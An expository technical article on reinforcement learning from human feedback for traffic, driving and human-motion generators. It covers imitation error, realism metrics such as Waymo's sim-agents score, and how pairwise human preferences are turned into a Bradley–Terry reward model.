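# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for trajectory and behaviour generators

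## Trajectory generators and the three stages of learning from human preferences

A trajectory generator is a model that produces motion. Given a starting context, such as a stretch of street or a line of text, it samples a sequence of positions, poses or control actions over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to improve such a model once it can imitate real behaviour. People compare samples of the model's output, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and further training teaches the generator to produce output that the second network scores highly. Researchers first developed the method for agents that move, before it became famous through chatbots.

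### Three generators and two designs

Developers of self-driving cars do much of their testing in simulation, because tests on real roads are expensive and risky. The simulation is only useful if the other road users behave like people. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) addresses the version of this simulation task used in a public challenge run by Waymo. The model gets one second of observed traffic and has to generate the next eight seconds of motion for up to 128 road users, at ten updates a second.

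*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that takes camera images, laser range measurements and a car's recent motion, and outputs a path for that car alone. Tencent's *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) animates a human body from text. It takes a sentence and a duration, and outputs a skeleton moving at 30 frames a second. Each frame has 201 numbers for the position and orientation of the body and the rotations and positions of its joints. A *rollout* is one sampled run of any such model from a given starting context.

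Most of these models follow one of two designs. The first, the autoregressive generator, works like a language model. It builds motion from a finite vocabulary of short moves, called motion tokens. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token based on everything that has happened so far, and the program samples one and adds it to the input for the next step. In Tian and Goel's traffic model, each step consists of one token per road user, and the probabilities depend on the earlier moves of everyone in the scene.

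A diffusion generator produces a whole path at once. Li and colleagues add random noise to recorded paths and train a network to predict that noise. To generate a path, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts until a clean path remains. HY-Motion uses a closely related method called flow matching. It draws a straight line $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ from noise $x_0$ to a recorded motion $x_1$ and trains the network to output the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ at points along the line. To generate a motion, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities.

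Both designs are used for driving and for text-to-motion generation. *Plan-R1* (2025) builds an autoregressive planner for a single car, while *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) starts from a diffusion model of whole traffic scenes. *UMO* (2026) lists text-to-motion models of both kinds. The HY-Motion team argues that tokens make motion less smooth, because rounding a pose to the nearest vocabulary entry loses detail. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a team with a rival design.

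### What imitation gets wrong

Training starts with recordings of real behaviour. The usual recipe, behavioural cloning, is plain supervised learning: adjust the network until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid H_t)$$

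where $\tau$ is a trajectory from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $s_{t+1}$ is its next state and $H_t$ is the recorded history up to that point. Diffusion models minimise an error in the predicted noise instead, to much the same end.

During training, the history $H_t$ is always real. In simulation, it consists of the model's own earlier output, a setup called closed loop, so errors can compound. If a simulated car ends one step slightly too near the kerb, where no recorded driver was, the next prediction is a little worse and takes the car even further from the recorded data.

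If the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps and never recovers, an error at step $t$ spoils the remaining $H - t$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can improve on this quadratic growth, even one that interacts with the expert as it learns. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run for a broad class of imitation algorithms, and that longer demonstrations do not help. Errors appear to compound less severely in discrete settings, according to the review of this literature in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

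These worst-case results show that hard problems exist, but not that any particular junction is one. It is also unclear whether a traffic model with motion tokens counts as discrete or continuous, since its choices are discrete but the resulting positions are continuous. Some generators don't have this problem. HY-Motion generates all the frames of a clip together, so no frame has to build on a finished earlier one. The same is true of a planner's path until the car drives part of it and plans again.

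The other fault comes from the loss itself. Maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution $p_\theta$ lies from the distribution $q$ of the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\,\bigl[\ln q(x) - \ln p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

Every term is weighted by $q(x)$, so behaviour that never occurs in the data adds nothing directly. Invented behaviour raises the divergence only by taking probability away from real behaviour, and this effect is small. A model that puts 2% of its probability on swerves no driver would make, but is otherwise perfect, has a divergence of $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02. An otherwise perfect model that gives only 0.01% probability to a real manoeuvre making up 2% of the data has a divergence of about 0.086, more than four times as large. That divergence grows without limit as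 the 0.01% shrinks towards zero.

So training favours a model that gives some probability to many different moves. Tian and Goel call this mass-covering behaviour and give it as their reason for further training after imitation. In a crowded scene, small chances of an absurd move add up. If each move has a one in a thousand chance of being absurd, independently of the others, then 30 cars making 80 moves each will make at least one absurd move in about 91% of rollouts. Either fault could explain why, in Cao and colleagues' starting model, an average of 27% of the road users in a scene collided or left the road, even with a setting that steered the model away from collisions.

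Li and colleagues describe nearly the opposite problem, that imitation captures an average driver and rarely produces less common styles, such as assertive overtaking. They attribute this to mode collapse, where a model keeps the most frequent behaviours and loses the rest. That would be a surprising effect of forward KL, which heavily penalises dropped behaviours. Their own formula suggests a simpler explanation. It treats the data as a weighted mixture of driving styles, so a perfect imitator would produce a rare style only as often as it appears in the data, which would still not satisfy someone who wanted that style.

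None of this strictly requires human judges. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) runs a traffic model on its own output during training and teaches it to return to the recorded next state. *Flow-ERD* points to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which penalises rollouts that are improbable under the data. But pulling a model towards the recording has a limit, because a simulated driver who waits a second longer than the recorded one may still be realistic. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) argues that relying on the recorded path keeps a traffic model from exploring alternatives. A person watching the simulation can accept the longer wait if it looks realistic.

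### The three stages on one street

A generator might be given a scene in which a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, with a pedestrian at the kerb, and asked to continue it five times. In the first rollout, the car drives through the pedestrian as it turns. In the second, it never moves, although the road has been clear for seconds. In the third, two oncoming cars overlap. In the fourth, the turning car jerks forward and stops for no reason. In the fifth, it creeps forward, waits for a gap and completes the turn.

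In the first stage, a person watches videos of these rollouts and picks the most realistic one. Cao and colleagues show five rollouts per scene, so each choice yields four preference labels, one for the winner over each of the others. If all five look wrong, the labeller can reject them all, and the recording of what happened at that junction is used as the winner instead.

The next stage trains a reward model, a network that takes in a rollout and returns a single number. Training raises the score of the preferred rollout in each pair relative to the other. People don't have to explain their preferences or write down rules about gaps and pedestrians. The trained network can then score many thousands of rollouts that no person has watched.

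In the last stage, the generator produces new rollouts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Without a constraint, this tends to fail because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores can be very inaccurate for behaviour unlike anything in them. If it has mostly learned to penalize collisions, it might give a very high score to a street where nobody moves. Researchers therefore keep a copy of the generator from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalize departures from it, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the new output distribution moves away from the old one. Cao and colleagues instead keep the original training loss in the objective.

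Much related work, some of it called RLHF, drops or replaces one of these stages. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a pretrained traffic model against an automatic realism score, without human labellers. These differences affect what each result can show about human preferences.

| Work | Output | What decides which behaviour is better | Reward model learned from human labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
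| Cao and colleagues | Traffic scene | People pick the most realistic rollout | Yes |
| *HY-Motion 1.0* | Body motion | People pick the better of two clips; automatic scores follow | No, the pairs train the generator directly |
| Li and colleagues | Path for one car | Closeness to recorded driving in the wanted style | No |
| Tian and Goel | Traffic scene | Closeness to the recorded scene | No |
| *RLFTSim* | Traffic scene | Automatic realism score | No |
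| *Plan-R1* | Path for one car | Principles of safety, comfort and rule compliance | No |

### From robots to text and back

RLHF was applied to robots before language models, although it is often said to have spread from language models to robots and cars. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to two 2011 papers that introduced the idea independently. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a candidate behaviour and an expert rank it against others. Their program learned from the rankings to estimate how good any behaviour was, and the robot used the estimate to build new candidates for the expert to rank. They tested this on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, applied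 a ranking method to rollouts. Work that used direct human ratings rather than comparisons is older than both papers.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced deep networks to the method and demonstrated it on simulated robots and Atari games. They described their algorithm as following the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, still presented preferences as a tool for control problems, useful when a body is too unlike a human's for a person to demonstrate the task. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the first application to language models to 2019 as well. Kaufmann and colleagues date the name RLHF to after 2019.

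Christiano's agents learned their behaviour through the feedback loop, whereas language-model researchers began with a large model that already wrote fluent text and used feedback to adjust it. Researchers on traffic, driving and animation have since adopted that order of work, along with many of the algorithms. Li and colleagues use an optimiser from work on language models, HY-Motion uses two methods of the same origin, and *DriveAnchor* (2026) lists several driving planners trained by reinforcement learning, some of them by fine-tuning a generative model. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2018 extension of Christiano's method that already trained the agent on human demonstrations first. The scale of the pretrained language models was new, and the practice of keeping the adjusted model close to the pretrained one was probably new too.

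### What changes when the output is motion

Lambert describes RLHF for language models as a simplified kind of reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, and in the standard setup its response does not determine the next prompt. In traffic, however, every move changes what the other drivers face next. *Plan-R1* accounts for this by training its planner among cars controlled by a frozen copy of the pretrained model, so that the surrounding traffic reacts.

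Unlike text, the output is also continuous, so a position can be off by three centimetres. Bodies and cars also obey physical limits. For example, a planted foot should not slide, and a car cannot move sideways. Researchers can build some of these limits into the model. Cao and colleagues have their model output acceleration and turning rate, which a simple equation of motion converts into positions. Researchers can check other limits with a program, without human labels, as HY-Motion does when it penalises foot sliding.

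Annotators produce the labels by watching video, and researchers disagree about how hard this is. Cao and colleagues consider it easy for anyone with driving experience after a short introduction. Tian and Goel consider it slow and costly, because the annotator has to follow the complex movements of a hundred or more road users. Scene size probably explains much of the disagreement. A single label for a busy junction also provides little information, because it does not identify which cars caused a bad rating.

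However, each traffic training scene comes from a log that also records what the people in it did next. Chatbot designers usually have no such record. Cao and colleagues use it as a substitute winner, Tian and Goel rank rollouts by their distance from it, and Li and colleagues reward closeness to it. But the record shows only one of many outcomes that could have followed from the same second of traffic, so a rollout that departs from it is not necessarily unrealistic.

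## What realism means and how it is measured

Comparing a rollout with the recording cannot show whether a generator is realistic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realistic simulated road users as those that match the distribution of real driving scenarios. Let $p(\tau \mid c)$ be the probability that real traffic continues from context $c$ with behaviour $\tau$, and $q(\tau \mid c)$ the probability that the generator does. Perfect realism means that $q = p$ in every context. Realism is therefore a property of the generator's whole distribution of behaviours. A single rollout is realistic only in the loose sense that $p$ gives it a reasonable probability.

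### What realism is not

Someone who watches one clip judges whether it could have happened. A generator can pass that test on every clip and still be unrealistic, for instance if its drivers never take the small gaps in traffic that some real drivers take. This omission can only be detected across many rollouts.

Safety is also different from realism. Montali and colleagues point out that a simulator in which nobody moves has no collisions. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), Wang, Xiang and colleagues steered a traffic model with hand-written rules for safe and legal driving. Collisions fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but Waymo's realism score, explained below, also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. The rules probably also made the rollouts less varied, since the rollout closest to the recording was on average 2.37 metres away from it, up from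 1.99. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents that learned largely by driving among copies of themselves collided less than an imitation model but had a lower realism score, 0.725 against 0.755.

Realism can't be defined as closeness to the recorded path, because a perfect replay of the recording would have no error. But the replayed drivers don't react when the self-driving car under test does something new. Montali and colleagues say that such replays greatly overstate how aggressive real drivers are.

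Matching a preferred style is a fourth goal. Training a planner towards one style, as Li and colleagues do, may be useful, but it deliberately moves the planner away from the mix of styles among human drivers. By contrast, the model in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) is designed to reproduce the population of drivers in the data when no style is set. A user can then adjust safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration for each driver.

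### Three hard cases

People occasionally crash, so a realistic generator has to crash at about the human rate in the same situations. Montali and colleagues accept this. Several entrants to their 2023 challenge designed their systems to minimise collisions, which the paper describes as trimming the tail of the distribution, because real drivers are sometimes distracted and a bad self-driving system should sometimes get hit. Deleting collisions after simulation may also remove those the self-driving car caused, which makes it look safer than it is. A single collision is therefore no evidence that a generator is unrealistic, but collisions in 5% of rollouts at an ordinary junction would be strong evidence.

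The next case is a legal but aggressive overtaking manoeuvre. Suppose 3% of drivers stuck behind a slow lorry would pull out into a tight gap. A realistic generator should produce this manoeuvre in about one of every 32 rollouts. Most viewers comparing that rollout with one of the other 31 would probably choose the other, even if asked strictly about realism, because common behaviour tends to look more realistic. A generator trained on such choices could stop producing the manoeuvre altogether.

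Suppose two cars reach a narrow stretch of road together, and the simulated driver yields where the recorded driver went first. If real drivers in that position go first 60% of the time, both outcomes are realistic. A generator whose driver always goes first is unrealistic, even though it matches this recording every time. But nobody can observe the 60% directly, because the scene happened only once.

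The definition also depends on what counts as the same context. Wang and colleagues note that the recording car's sensors miss whatever is out of range or hidden behind another vehicle. A driver who stopped for an obstacle the sensors missed therefore appears in the data to have stopped for no reason. A generator that matches the data perfectly will include such stops on streets where every obstacle is visible, which a viewer would rightly call unrealistic.

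### Displacement error

The simplest measure is displacement error, the average distance between generated and recorded positions. For rollout $r$ with $N$ road users and $T$ time steps, it is

$$\mathrm{ADE}_r = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert \hat{x}^{(r)}_{i,t} - x_{i,t}\bigr\rVert$$

Researchers report either the mean over all rollouts (ADE) or the smallest value among them (minADE).

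A car that yields can have a larger average error than one that hits a cyclist. Suppose the recorded car crosses at a steady 5 metres per second, while the simulated car waits two seconds and then follows the same path at the same speed. It falls 10 metres behind and stays there, so its average error over eight seconds is $(2 \times 5 + 6 \times 10)/8 = 8.75$ metres. A car that follows the recording half a metre to one side and hits a cyclist has an error of 0.5 metres. The other driver's error also grows when the simulated car yields, because that driver waited in the recording but sensibly takes the gap in the rollout.

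After such a divergence, the simulated car can reduce its error only by speeding up to catch up with its recorded position. *RLFTSim* makes the same objection for dangerous situations, where abruptly returning to the recorded path may not be the most realistic next move.

Taking the minimum over rollouts helps, because one rollout in which the car goes first is enough. But minADE ignores the other rollouts, so a generator with one good rollout and 31 absurd ones can get an excellent score. In the 2023 challenge, systems with a low minADE tended to score well on realism, while plain ADE showed no such trend. For example, MTR+++ had an ADE of 2.1 metres and a realism score of 0.608, while the top system had an ADE of 3.9 metres and scored 0.645.

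### Histogram distances and failure rates

Another approach ignores individual paths and compares statistics. Researchers collect every acceleration in the simulated traffic and every acceleration in the recordings, make a histogram of each, and compute the Wasserstein distance between them. This is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work means the share of values moved times the distance they move. With bins of width $\Delta$ and cumulative shares $F_p$ and $F_q$,

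$$W(p,q) = \Delta \sum_{k} \bigl|F_p(k) - F_q(k)\bigr|$$

If 20% of real accelerations are $-1$ m/s², 60% are 0 and 20% are $+1$, and the simulated shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, the distance is 0.4 m/s². The same calculation works for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that switches between speeding up and braking every tenth of a second has abnormally high jerk, even if each acceleration is normal.

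Pooling discards the context, so a simulator whose drivers brake hard on empty roads and gently at crossings could have the same histogram as real traffic. Montali and colleagues found that comparisons over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity.

Tian and Goel use the same mathematics for their ranking of rollouts. For each road user, they match the features $\phi$ of the simulated time steps with those of the recorded steps at the lowest total cost, and add up the results:

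$$d(\xi_s,\xi_e) = \sum_{i}\min_{\mu}\sum_{t,t'} \bar{c}\bigl(\phi(o^i_{t,s}),\phi(o^i_{t',e})\bigr)\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the penalty for a mismatch and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is how much of simulated step $t$ is matched to recorded step $t'$. Any simulated step can match any recorded step, so a short delay need not add a large penalty, but the result still measures closeness to the recorded steps.

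The failure rate is the share of road users who collide or leave the road. Over $R$ rollouts,

$$F = \frac{1}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{road user } i \text{ collides or leaves the road in rollout } r\bigr]$$

Some researchers instead count the scenes that contain a collision. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes a scene collision rate that covers collisions between any two simulated road users. If each of 30 road users in a scene has an independent 1% chance of failure, about 26% of scenes will contain at least one failure. Either rate measures realism only if the target is the human rate rather than zero.

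### The realism meta-metric

Waymo has one real future for each scene but can require any number of simulated ones. The challenge therefore scores a generator by how probable the recorded future is under its rollouts. Estimating the probability of an entire traffic scene from a few samples is hopeless, so the metric breaks behaviour into separate features. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the page for the current version, lists ten:

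- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision (for vehicles only).
- **Map:** road departures, distance to the road edge, and running a red light (for vehicles only).

For each scene, the generator produces 32 rollouts of 80 steps. That gives $32 \times 80 = 2{,}560$ speeds for each car, which the program sorts into bins (20 in *RLFTSim*'s description). The share in each bin is an estimated probability $\hat{P}$. The program then looks up the bin $k^*$ of the recorded speed at each step and takes the geometric mean of those probabilities. For feature $d$, road user $a$ and step $t$,

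$$m_d = \Bigl[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat{P}_{d,a}\bigl(k^*_{d,a,t}\bigr)\Bigr]^{1/|V|}, \qquad \mathrm{score} = \sum_d w_d\,m_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

where $V$ contains the road users and steps with valid data. The final result is the average over scenes. For collisions and road departures, the program only registers whether the event happened at any point in a rollout, as Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, explains.

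Montali and colleagues set the weights by hand and gave collisions and road departures double weight to promote safety. In the later version that Cornelisse analyses, those two features each carry 25% of the total weight, and the four motion features together carry 20%. The group scores in *RLFTSim*'s results imply weights of 45% for interaction as a whole and 35% for the map.

A small version is easy to work by hand. It uses the car turning left across traffic, with four rollouts of four steps, three speed bins, and two features.

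| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | stopped | stopped | slow | fast | no |
| Rollout A | stopped | stopped | slow | fast | no |
| Rollout B | stopped | slow | slow | fast | no |
| Rollout C | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped | no |
| Rollout D | stopped | slow | fast | fast | yes |

Of the 16 simulated speeds, 8 are "stopped", 4 "slow" and 4 "fast", so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The speed score for the recorded sequence is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.25)^{1/4} \approx 0.354$. Three of the four rollouts have no collision, like the recording, so the collision score is 0.75. If the collision score has twice the weight of the speed score, the overall score is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.354) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.75) \approx 0.618$.

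Four exact copies of the recording would also get 0.354 for speed, because their histogram is the same, and their total would be about 0.785. So even a perfect copy scores below 1, and the car that never moves in rollout C does not lower the score here, because faster rollouts make up for it. Both effects come from pooling the time steps. Montali and colleagues pooled them because otherwise a simulated driver would have to do everything at the same moment as the recorded one. In their 2023 results, copies of the recorded future scored 0.722, which they treated as a practical ceiling.

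The metric favours variety. One model scored 11% higher with 32 different sampled rollouts than with 32 copies of its most likely rollout.

### Versions and present scores

Scores from different years are not comparable because Waymo has changed how it calculates them. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the report on that year's winning entry, gives a score of 0.5168. Waymo improved its calculation of collisions and road departures in December 2023, according to its *Sim Agents (v0)*. After that change, an enhanced version of the winning system scores 0.645 in Montali and colleagues' table and 0.7469 in *RLFTSim*'s, which uses the 2025 weights. The 2025 version of the metric added the red-light feature and limited time to collision to vehicles.

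Waymo's *Challenges* page says that there is no formal challenge in 2026 but that the leaderboards remain open. *RLFTSim*, whose training maximises this very score, reports these results on Waymo's private test scenes:

| Model | Score | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLFTSim* | 0.7867 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9210 |
| TrajTok, a 2025 entry | 0.7861 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9231 |
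| SMART-tiny with closed-loop supervised fine-tuning | 0.7856 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9205 |
| SMART-tiny, retrained by imitation | 0.7824 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9180 |
| Enhanced 2023 winner | 0.7469 | 0.4503 | 0.7706 | 0.8859 |

The scores in the table are not quite official, because *RLFTSim* gives every model a perfect 1 on the red-light feature, for which older entries had no result. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party listing with entries up to January 2026, ranks SMART-R1 first with 0.7858. The entries there that have the same motion and interaction scores as TrajTok and the fine-tuned SMART-tiny have totals about 0.001 lower than those in the table. If RLFTSim's total were lowered by a similar amount, it would be practically tied with SMART-R1.

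The ranking at the top means little, because *RLFTSim* leads TrajTok by only 0.0006 and its own tests on validation scenes give a standard error of about 0.0003 per score. Low motion scores also do not show that the cars move badly, since in 2023 even copies of the real future motion scored 0.33 for acceleration and 0.56 for speed.

### How far to trust the score

Cornelisse tested the metric on constructed cases. Copies of the recorded future in collision-free scenes scored 0.82, and adding one collision to every rollout lowered the score to 0.57. Adding collisions at every step of a single rollout barely changed the score, so a brief contact counts the same as a series of crashes.

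One test used 5,000 training scenes and a driver that copies the human exactly but never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, because 4.2% of the recorded trajectories in the sample contain a collision and 16.3% contain a road departure. Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors. If so, the fault lies mainly in the data, since a driver with no failures would be unrealistic if the recorded failures had really happened. Still, a generator can gain points by reproducing errors in the recordings.

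The formula can also have the opposite effect and favour a generator that collides less often than real drivers do. Suppose each scene has one evaluated driver, and 4% of such drivers really collide. A generator with the correct collision rate gets $0.96 \times 0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.04 \approx 0.92$ on average for that feature, while one that never collides gets about 0.96, because the challenge averages probabilities over scenes rather than their logarithms. In scenes with many evaluated drivers, the product in the formula reverses the advantage, since one recorded collision to which the generator assigns almost zero probability greatly lowers the score for the whole scene.

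None of these tests involves human judges. Waymo's researchers chose the weights by hand, so it is unclear whether a person watching the rollouts would notice a gain of 0.004, which is roughly how much *RLFTSim* improves on its starting model. A viewer could immediately spot the car in rollout C, which the speed histogram does not reveal, but would need to watch a great many rollouts to notice that nobody ever overtakes.

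## Turning human judgements of behaviour into a reward model

Researchers can ask people about rollouts in several ways, and each requires the viewer to be able to judge something slightly different. People answer with choices or marks, but a reward model has to produce scores. To convert the answers into scores, researchers make a statistical assumption about how people choose.

### Ways of asking

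Researchers usually ask people which of two short clips is better. Christiano and colleagues showed clips of one to two seconds, and the viewer could pick either clip, call it a tie, or decline to compare them. This is easy for viewers, who don't need a rating scale or have to remember their earlier answers. However, it assumes that everything that matters is visible in the clip. The standard reward functions for Christiano's simulated robots penalise large torques, and the researchers removed those penalties because a viewer can't see torque in a video. Similarly, a viewer who sees two seconds of a waiting car can't tell that the car never moves.

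The two clips in each of their pairs also generally began in different situations. A robot that starts on its feet will tend to look better than one that starts on its back, regardless of what they do next. In the Atari games, the researchers told raters to judge only the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

A traffic generator avoids this problem because it can continue the same scene many times. The viewer can pick the best of several rollouts, as Cao and colleagues' labellers do with five, and any difference between the rollouts comes from the behaviour. A choice among five gives slightly less information per video than a choice between two, since it carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits for five videos, against one bit for two. It also doesn't rank the four rejected rollouts. A larger set helps more when the generator is poor. If only 30% of rollouts look acceptable,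 a pair contains at least one acceptable rollout 51% of the time, and a set of five does 83% of the time.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets viewers compare whole groups of clips. The program clusters clips with similar motion. The viewer picks two clusters, moves or removes any clip that doesn't belong, and chooses the better group. A group of eight clips and a group of five form 40 possible pairs between them, but the program samples only eight, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers used all the pairs, the trained agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

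This format assumes that similar motions should be judged similarly. That seems reasonable for a robot learning to walk but risky for traffic, where two rollouts can differ by half a metre and only one hits a cyclist.

The evidence for groupwise comparison is weaker than the reported 69% gain in the trained agents' normalised reward suggests. The gain comes from simulated judges, which also used the true rewards to decide which groups to compare. They averaged 690 preference labels per run, against 400 for pairwise comparison. When Kompatscher and colleagues held the number of labels equal, groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than ordinary pairs, with a normalised score of about 0 against 0.58. Groups chosen by the simulated judge reached 0.92, but the difference from pairs had a p-value of 0.08. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting more labels and choosing informative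 comparisons. In a separate test with experts, the groupwise interface yielded 87% more labels than pairwise comparison.

Finally, a viewer can watch one long episode and mark the moments where things get better or worse. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) used this format for DeepMind agents that follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated house. The viewer must know what the agent is supposed to achieve. A pedestrian in a simulated street has no stated goal, so a viewer could mark the moment she walks into a wall but would find little to mark as progress.

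### From choices to a loss

Suppose every rollout $\tau$ has a true score $R(\tau)$, but a viewer perceives it with some random error $\varepsilon$. The viewer prefers rollout A to rollout B whenever $R(A) + \varepsilon_A > R(B) + \varepsilon_B$. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show which errors lead to the usual formula. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of preferring A is

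$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed errors would instead give an older model with a similar curve. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to its better fit and easier mathematics.

The errors can come from one viewer who answers inconsistently or from viewers who disagree with each other. The formula treats both cases alike. If 69% of people always prefer cautious driving and 31% always prefer assertive driving, the reward model will give cautious driving a moderately higher score, and it will be impossible to tell from that score that there were two groups.

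For trajectories, Christiano and colleagues make the score a sum of rewards $r_\theta$ that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each time step:

$$R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, or what the agent observes of it, and $a_t$ is the action. Training then looks for the parameters that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the loss

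$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Bigl[\mu_A \ln P_\theta(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P_\theta(B \succ A)\Bigr]$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the viewer chose A, the reverse if the viewer chose B, and both equal one half for a tie.

If the rewards in clip A add up to 2.0 and those in clip B to 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a viewer prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the viewer chooses A and $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the viewer chooses B. An unexpected choice changes the network more than an expected one because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $P - \mu_A$. Choosing A raises the difference with strength 0.31, while choosing B lowers it with strength 0.69.

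Because the score is a sum, this push applies equally to the reward of every step in the clip. One label can't show which moment decided the viewer's choice. The network can only learn this from many clips, where collisions keep appearing in the rejected ones while everything else varies.

People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assume that a tenth of answers are random. This changes the probability in the example to $0.9 \times 0.69 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.67$. The assumption has little effect on the loss when two scores are close, but it can have a large effect when they are far apart. If the scores differ by 8, the plain model gives the lower-scoring option a probability of about 0.0003, so one misclick produces a loss of about 8. With the allowance for random answers, every option has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed 3.

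A choice among several rollouts needs a slightly different formula. Under the same Gumbel errors, the probability of picking rollout $i$ out of $K$ is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

Researchers can instead split a best-of-five choice into four pairs, comparing the winner with each of the other options, but this treats one judgement as four independent ones. When all five scores are equal, the formula above pushes the winner's score up with strength 0.8, while the four pairs together push it up with strength $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The pairs still move the scores in the right direction, but they give the judgement too much weight.

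### What the labels leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the network added 5 to both scores in the example, they would become 7.0 and 6.2, and the predicted probability would still be 0.69. The labels therefore determine the scores only up to a constant. Christiano and colleagues shift the network's outputs to have an average of zero.

When every comparison is between rollouts of the same scene, adding a constant to all of that scene's rewards doesn't change the predicted preferences. The labels therefore give no direct information about whether a good rollout at a quiet junction should score higher than a mediocre one at a busy junction. Sun and colleagues argue that, for language models, comparing answers to different prompts can produce better reward models, but viewers may find it much harder to compare rollouts from different traffic scenes.

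The constant can do harm when the reward model scores individual steps and runs vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses one point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of equally long clips by the same amount, so the preference probabilities do not change. But the agent now earns one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length. The problem also doesn't arise in Waymo's traffic challenge, where all rollouts are equally long.

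The spread of the scores, by contrast, is meaningful because it reflects how consistently people choose. If two rollouts' scores differ by 1, about 73% of answers favour the higher-scoring one. Sun and colleagues argue that the spread hardly matters, since a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly to identify the best one.

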